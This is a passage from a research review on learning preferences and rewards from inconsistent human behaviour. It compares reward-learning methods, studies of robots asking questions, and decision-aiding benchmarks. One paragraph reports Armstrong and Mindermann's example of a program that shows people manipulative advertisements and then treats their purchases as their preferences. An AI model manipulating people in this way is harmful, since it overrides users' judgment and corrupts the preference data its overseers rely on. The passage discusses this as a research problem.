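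This is consistent with the last row of the table, where a wrong β does no harm, because the criteria for judging a reward differ between the two papers. The criterion in that row is how the reward ranks policies, and a wrong β leaves the ranking unchanged because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant. Villin and colleagues judge a reward by the performance of an agent that chooses partly at random, and the size of the reward determines how random its choices are.

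Their bound is useful when the expert is good, because the learned reward then does about as well as the expert. It helps little with the smoker, whose losses are large, or with Christiano's hope for a program that makes better decisions than the people it learned from.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can keep every explanation that fits the behaviour and look for conclusions on which they all agree, as robust ordinal regression does with necessary preferences. This fails if there is no limit on the planner, because every reward then fits the behaviour and no preference holds under all of them.

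Kim and colleagues supply a limit. For each demonstrator, someone declares a number ε, and the method keeps only the rewards for which

(highest total reward possible) − (total reward of the demonstrator) ≤ ε.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. No demonstrator has to be good at the task, as long as their mistakes differ enough for their combined constraints to exclude the wrong rewards.

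In one test, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals. Each knew how to use only one portal, so all of them took poor routes. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best behaviour scored below the maximum possible under the learned reward. This shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewarded what most demonstrators did. In another test, a language model learned from one to five demonstrators, who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. It preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average across the five group sizes, and 75 per cent of the time with all five demonstrators. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent.

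These results show that a learner can go beyond imitation and learn good behaviour from demonstrators who are all bad at the task. But each demonstrator was right about something the others got wrong. If all of them had smoked, combining their constraints would not have revealed that smoking was a mistake.

The choice of ε is a normative assumption. To set it for the smoker, someone would have to say how much worse the smoker's life is than it could be, which is close to what the observer wanted to find out. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking the results, but that requires another way to tell good results from bad. A reward that is the same everywhere also satisfies any limit. To rule it out, they choose the reward that puts the largest gap between the demonstrators and some policy the analyst believes is much worse.

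### Asking about what behaviour leaves open

A person carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop may sometimes pass close to it and sometimes not, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they are too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows why a robot cannot tell these explanations apart by watching. Its version of the Boltzmann model gives each feature of a movement, such as distance from the laptop, a weight θ for how much it matters to the person and a level β for how much attention they pay to it. Only the product βθ affects behaviour, so a weight of zero and an attention level of zero produce the same behaviour.

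Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily than the old ones for that feature.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The robot asked for further demonstrations without giving a reason, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and worsened by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Much of the benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the reward worsened even when the robot named the feature, and when Merker and colleagues applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.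 Participants did not report less effort when the robot named the feature, and they liked this no better than seeing what it had learned.

The study also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out which features a person cares about. The participants knew in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent, and the robot always named the right feature. In the simulations, a language model selected the features a typical person would care about, which is a sensible shortcut but also another normative assumption. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

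Of the six views of inconsistency, only the one that treats it as a conflict relies on asking the person which judgment to give up. Two others often need a question as well: the rough set analyst may ask what the data are missing, and an analyst who suspects disagreement may ask who gave each answer and when. The remaining three judge mistakes from the examples alone, and each has a planner built in:

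| View | What counts as a mistake | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Whatever the closest model fails to reproduce | The model has the right form and slips are small |
| Conflict | Whatever the person withdraws | Second thoughts are better than first ones |
| Missing information | Nothing, until someone finds the cause | A better score never counts against an alternative |
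| Random noise | Choosing the less valuable option | People choose the better option more often |
| Bias | Whatever a known bias explains | The list includes the right bias |
| Disagreement | Nothing, once the answers are sorted | Each person is consistent in given circumstances |

The theorem still applies when the analyst asks people what they want, because an answer is also behaviour. Christiano's lookup table includes everything the person would say, and the anti-greedy planner fits a smoker who says "I want to quit" just as well as one who says nothing. Asking helps only if the analyst assumes that people understand the question, answer sincerely and know something about their own wants. Those assumptions are much weaker than a complete model of a planner, and the person can object if the analyst gets something wrong. But the assumptions may fail when someone accepts a correction just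 to end the interview.

People's answers are also less reliable when the program asking the questions can influence the person answering. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy what is advertised and concludes that they like the products. Under one pair of planner and reward, the advertisements helped people get what they wanted, and under another, the advertisements overrode their judgment. Both pairs predict the same purchases, and if the advertisements were persuasive enough, the buyers may also give the same answers whichever pair is correct.

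## How the methods have been tested

Each view of inconsistency has its own methods, and researchers in machine learning and decision aiding disagree about what it means for a method to work well.

In machine learning, a good preference model is one that predicts choices it has not seen. Researchers set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest and count the errors on the part they set aside. Hüllermeier and Słowiński doubt that such a test can decide between the two fields. Comparing their end results "would not be meaningful", they write, because people use the methods in different contexts and there is no objective truth for either to reach. Decision makers also learn during the process, and nobody can measure how much. The two fields differ on several points that affect testing:

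| | Machine learning | Decision aiding |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Often very many, collected in advance | Few, because people get tired |
| Contradictions | Expected, and treated as noise | Corrected, or represented with rough sets |
| Decision maker's role | Supplies labels, if consulted at all | Takes part throughout |
| Target | Accuracy across a population | A good decision for one person or a known group |
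| Shared test data | Plentiful | Rare |
| Success | Few errors on unseen examples | A satisfied decision maker |

Hüllermeier and Słowiński acknowledge that satisfaction is difficult to measure. The analyst and the decision maker repeat rounds of questions, modelling and recommendations until the decision maker accepts the result or decides to change the problem. The number of acceptances would be a poor measure of satisfaction, because a decision maker who rejects one recommendation gets another.

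Accuracy has a different problem because measuring it requires a correct answer. A diagnosis can be checked against the disease the patient has, but there may be no correct choice of therapy. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that records of past decisions contain, at best, a hint of how well the chosen option turned out. The records also reflect the biases of the people who made the decisions.

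These are good reasons not to rely on accuracy alone, but they don't rule out every comparison. A month after the interview, an analyst could ask the client to choose among flats they haven't discussed, and check which method's model predicts the choices best. This would be a fair test even if the client formed the preferences during the interview, as long as those preferences haven't changed since.

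### When accuracy rewards mistakes

The flat buyer who attends every viewing at noon shows what can go wrong. This buyer really prefers flat A but usually picks flat B, because the noon sun flatters it. In the evening, that effect disappears. Suppose one model has learned the buyer's real values and another has learned to copy the noon choices:

| Model | Correct at noon | Correct in the evening |
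|---|---|---|
| Real values, predicts A | 12% | 73% |
| Copies noon choices, predicts B | 88% | 27% |

If the researcher divides the noon viewings at random into training and test data, the second model does much better. Testing on evening viewings reverses the result. Researchers who suspect a bias should test on choices made in different circumstances, but this only works if the bias is absent in some circumstances and someone already suspects it.

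A model can also have high average accuracy but always be wrong about one group. For the chatbot that advises on university admissions, a model that always predicts a preference for leaving out the grant is 80 per cent accurate, but wrong about every student who needs the grant. Hüllermeier and Słowiński raise the same concern about decisions that affect ethnic minorities.

### Simulated decision makers

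Researchers can work around the lack of a correct answer by simulating the decision maker. They choose a value function, use it to generate examples, and check how closely a method recovers the function or predicts further choices. This is established practice in multiobjective optimisation, where a program searches a large space of possible solutions, such as designs for a machine. That branch of decision aiding does have shared test problems, and a simulated decision maker can answer the program's questions without tiring.

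Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting*, compared additive models whose curves were straight lines, joined line segments, smooth splines or any shape that never falls. The alternatives were real, but the judgments came from simulated value functions of varying complexity, and an alternative could belong to several classes with different degrees of credibility. Liu and colleagues measured how often the right class was among the model's top few, and how well the model's ordering agreed with the simulated one. Such a test can show how much worse a model performs when its curves are too stiff or too flexible for the function behind the examples, but not what shape real people's value functions have.

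Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, tested their method on simulated users and on real people's film ratings. The method makes a prediction only if all the simplest models that explain the examples give the same one. The simulated users had preferences that a model of the assumed kind fits perfectly, which the researchers describe as an ideal setting. The real ratings came from 50 people who had each rated at least 100 films on a scale from 1 to 10. Eight yes-or-no features, mostly genres, described each film.

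The film data contain a kind of conflict that the ideal setting excludes. If a user rates two comedies with the same eight features 9 and 3, no function of those features can reproduce both ratings. The user has probably not made a mistake, since the acting may have been better in the first film, just as damp walls may explain why someone rejected flat W. Results from the ideal setting are therefore weak evidence of how well a method works when descriptions are incomplete.

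When a method can decline to answer, a fair report gives the number of answers as well as the accuracy, and compares methods on the same questions. Suppose one method answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 38 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The first has the higher accuracy, at 95 per cent, but it may have answered only the easy questions. If the second also gets 38 of those 40 right, it is equally accurate on them and gives 42 more correct answers on the rest.

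### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can test how well a method handles inconsistency by corrupting some of the examples and seeing what it recovers. Reward-model researchers do this often, but the results depend on how they create the errors. CleanRM, for example, did best in a test where the flipped labels followed the kind of pattern it was built to correct. The test doesn't show how common that kind of error is among human raters.

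The twenty flats from the discussion of rough sets, where the best flat is marked "reject", show how much depends on the simulation. One researcher might have produced these examples by adding a misclick. Another might have given the best flat damp walls and left damp out of the data. The examples are identical, but the two researchers would score the methods differently:

| Why the best flat is marked "reject" | Method that overrules this judgment | Method that keeps it |
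|---|---|---|
| Misclick | 20 of 20 correct | 19 of 20 correct |
| Damp walls | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |

A simulation with random errors favors methods that assume random errors. Researchers would learn more by generating several sets of examples, each with a different source of inconsistency (slips, missing criteria, biases or a mixture of people), and testing every method on every set. This would show how much worse a method performs when it assumes the wrong source. They would still need evidence about real people to know which sets matter most.

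### Sorting benchmarks

Martyn's doctoral dissertation (2023), *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis methods inspired by other sub-disciplines of artificial intelligence*, shows that the fields can at least be compared directly. Martyn tested methods from both on nine public two-class data sets, which contain from just over a hundred to about 1,700 alternatives described by four to eight criteria. One data set comes from a survey that asked students which job candidates they would hire.

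All nine data sets contain inconsistent examples. In some, an alternative belongs to a worse class than another that it dominates. These conflicts limit how well many of the methods can do. If a test set contains flats T and W, a model that respects dominance can classify at most one of them correctly.

Martyn used 80, 50 or 20 per cent of each data set for training and the rest for testing, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The 20 per cent condition is closest to decision aiding because it uses only about 20 to 340 training examples, although even 20 is a lot to ask of one person. One measure was the share of alternatives that the model put in the wrong class. Another was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random member of the better class above a random member of the worse one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

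Four methods were among the best on every measure:

- ANN-UTADIS, an additive value function fitted with the training techniques of neural networks
- a neural version of the Choquet integral, which allows criteria to interact
- Choquistic regression, which combines a Choquet integral with logistic noise
- kernel logistic regression, a flexible machine learning method

ANN-PROMETHEE, which compares alternatives in pairs on each criterion, was in the leading group on AUC only. It usually put two alternatives in the right order but made more mistakes in assigning them to classes. This can happen when the cut-off is in the wrong place. For example, a model can rank every acceptable flat above every unacceptable one but still reject half of the acceptable ones because its cut-off is too strict. MORE, a method that learns decision rules, was not in the leading group on any measure.

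All the models did worse on the more inconsistent data sets. Additive and interacting models both did well, so the benchmarks do not clearly favour either form. The fitting method also seems to matter, since ANN-UTADIS did significantly better on unseen examples than UTADIS, which fits the same additive form by linear programming.

Martyn gives several reasons for this. One is that UTADIS minimises the sum of the distances by which alternatives miss their classes, while AUC measures something else. This can't be the whole explanation, because ANN-UTADIS minimises the average of those distances, and the function with the smallest average also has the smallest sum. Martyn also says that the neural version's curves are more flexible and that adding random noise to the training scores helps prevent overfitting. Adding noise looks more important than flexibility, since ANN-UTADIS also beat a version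 of UTADIS with a breakpoint at every score in the data.

These results are more useful for predicting a large set of past judgments than for choosing between the six views. In the hiring survey, for example, two students may have disagreed about similar candidates without either making a mistake, but the test counts a failure to reproduce either judgment as an error. The test also leaves out the conversation in which a decision maker might have explained or withdrawn an answer.

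### Agreement and stability

When there is no correct answer to compare with, researchers sometimes check whether different methods agree. Brunelli and colleagues applied Best-Worst Disaggregation, UTASTAR and a third method, DOR, to 38 European countries, using one logistics expert's judgments of five of them. All three methods ranked Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden as the top three. Kendall's τ was between 0.933 and 0.960, so any two methods ordered about 2 to 3 per cent of the pairs of countries differently, and no country's rank differed by more than three places.

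This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three methods learned from the same judgments. Brunelli and colleagues derived the inputs for UTASTAR and DOR from the answers the expert had given for their own method. The learned weights also differed considerably, with service quality weighted 0.428 in one model and 0.628 in another. If such different weights give almost the same ranking, we cannot tell from the ranking which weights are the expert's. Countries with good logistics may tend to score well on all six criteria, in which case almost any sensible set of weights would produce a similar order. The expert did not rank the other 33 countries, so the predictions for them could not be checked.

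Analysts also commonly test a model's stability by varying its parameters within the range that the examples allow and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But in the logistics study, the version of the model that fitted worse was more stable. When the expert gave ranges such as "3 to 4 times as good" and the curves had one breakpoint, the model fitted perfectly but left many pairs of countries undecided. When the curves were simplified to straight lines, the model no longer fitted, but it produced a complete ranking.

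A recommendation can look robust because the model is too rigid to represent the expert's answers. The method keeps only the functions with the smallest possible misfit to those answers. If any function fits perfectly, usually many do, but when none does, only a few may tie for the closest fit. Analysts should therefore check the fit before relying on a recommendation's stability, and see whether the recommendation stays the same when a slightly larger misfit is allowed.

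*Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* also relies on stability. Its supplier example is hypothetical, and the eight comparisons are consistent, so the example doesn't test the formula for inconsistent ones. When the paper varies the number of segments in each curve, pollution remains the most common criterion in the minimal sets that reproduce the comparisons. It appears in 9 of 14 sets with four segments, 13 of 17 with five and 14 of 18 with six. But there is no independent evidence that the expert cared about pollution.

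The recommendation is less stable. Supplier 2 comes first when the penalty for bends in the curves is low or moderate. When the penalty is high enough to make every curve straight, supplier 5 comes first and supplier 2 drops to third. The paper describes the differences between the rankings as insignificant, partly because the same four suppliers always take the top four places. That is fair if the manufacturer wants a shortlist, but not if it will buy from only one supplier. A better test would simulate an expert who uses, say, three known criteria, add a few contradictory answers, and check whether the method identifies those three.

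### Experiments with people

The case for learning from examples depends partly on the claim that people find it easier to judge whole alternatives than to state weights. Brunelli and colleagues support this by counting comparisons. Rating five countries against the best and worst of them takes seven comparisons, while weighting six criteria the same way takes nine. They conclude that their method reduces cognitive load, but they did not measure it, and seven comparisons can be more tiring than nine if each one is harder.

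Other studies of real people addressed different questions. Most of the 128 Portuguese car buyers could judge alternatives without violating dominance, but they did not also state weights, so the study cannot show whether judging alternatives is easier than stating weights. The twelve people who taught a robot arm reported how much effort it took, but that study compared ways of asking for demonstrations.

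A direct test would randomly assign people either to state weights or to judge examples. Researchers could record how long each task takes and how tiring people find it, then return a month later to see whose answers have changed and which models better predict new choices. They could also show each person two models, one fitted to their own answers and one to a stranger's. If people accept the stranger's model just as readily, their acceptance is not evidence that a model describes them.

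The logistics study provides a little evidence about repairs. The expert resolved the conflict between Latvia and Greece by changing her two ratings of Greece, which reduced the inconsistency ratio from 0.214 to 0.125. But she made the changes using a chart that marked in green the values that would improve consistency. The lower ratio therefore shows that she could follow the chart, but it doesn't show whether the new ratings were closer to what she thought of Greece.

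With participants' consent to some deception, researchers could secretly reverse one of each participant's recorded answers so that it conflicts with others, then ask the participant to choose a repair. Because they would know which answer was wrong, they could count how often people restore it and how often they change a sincere answer instead. Varying the order of the repairs would show how many people just pick the first one. People may find it easier to spot an answer they never gave than to recognise their own mistake, so the results would probably overstate how well people correct ordinary slips.
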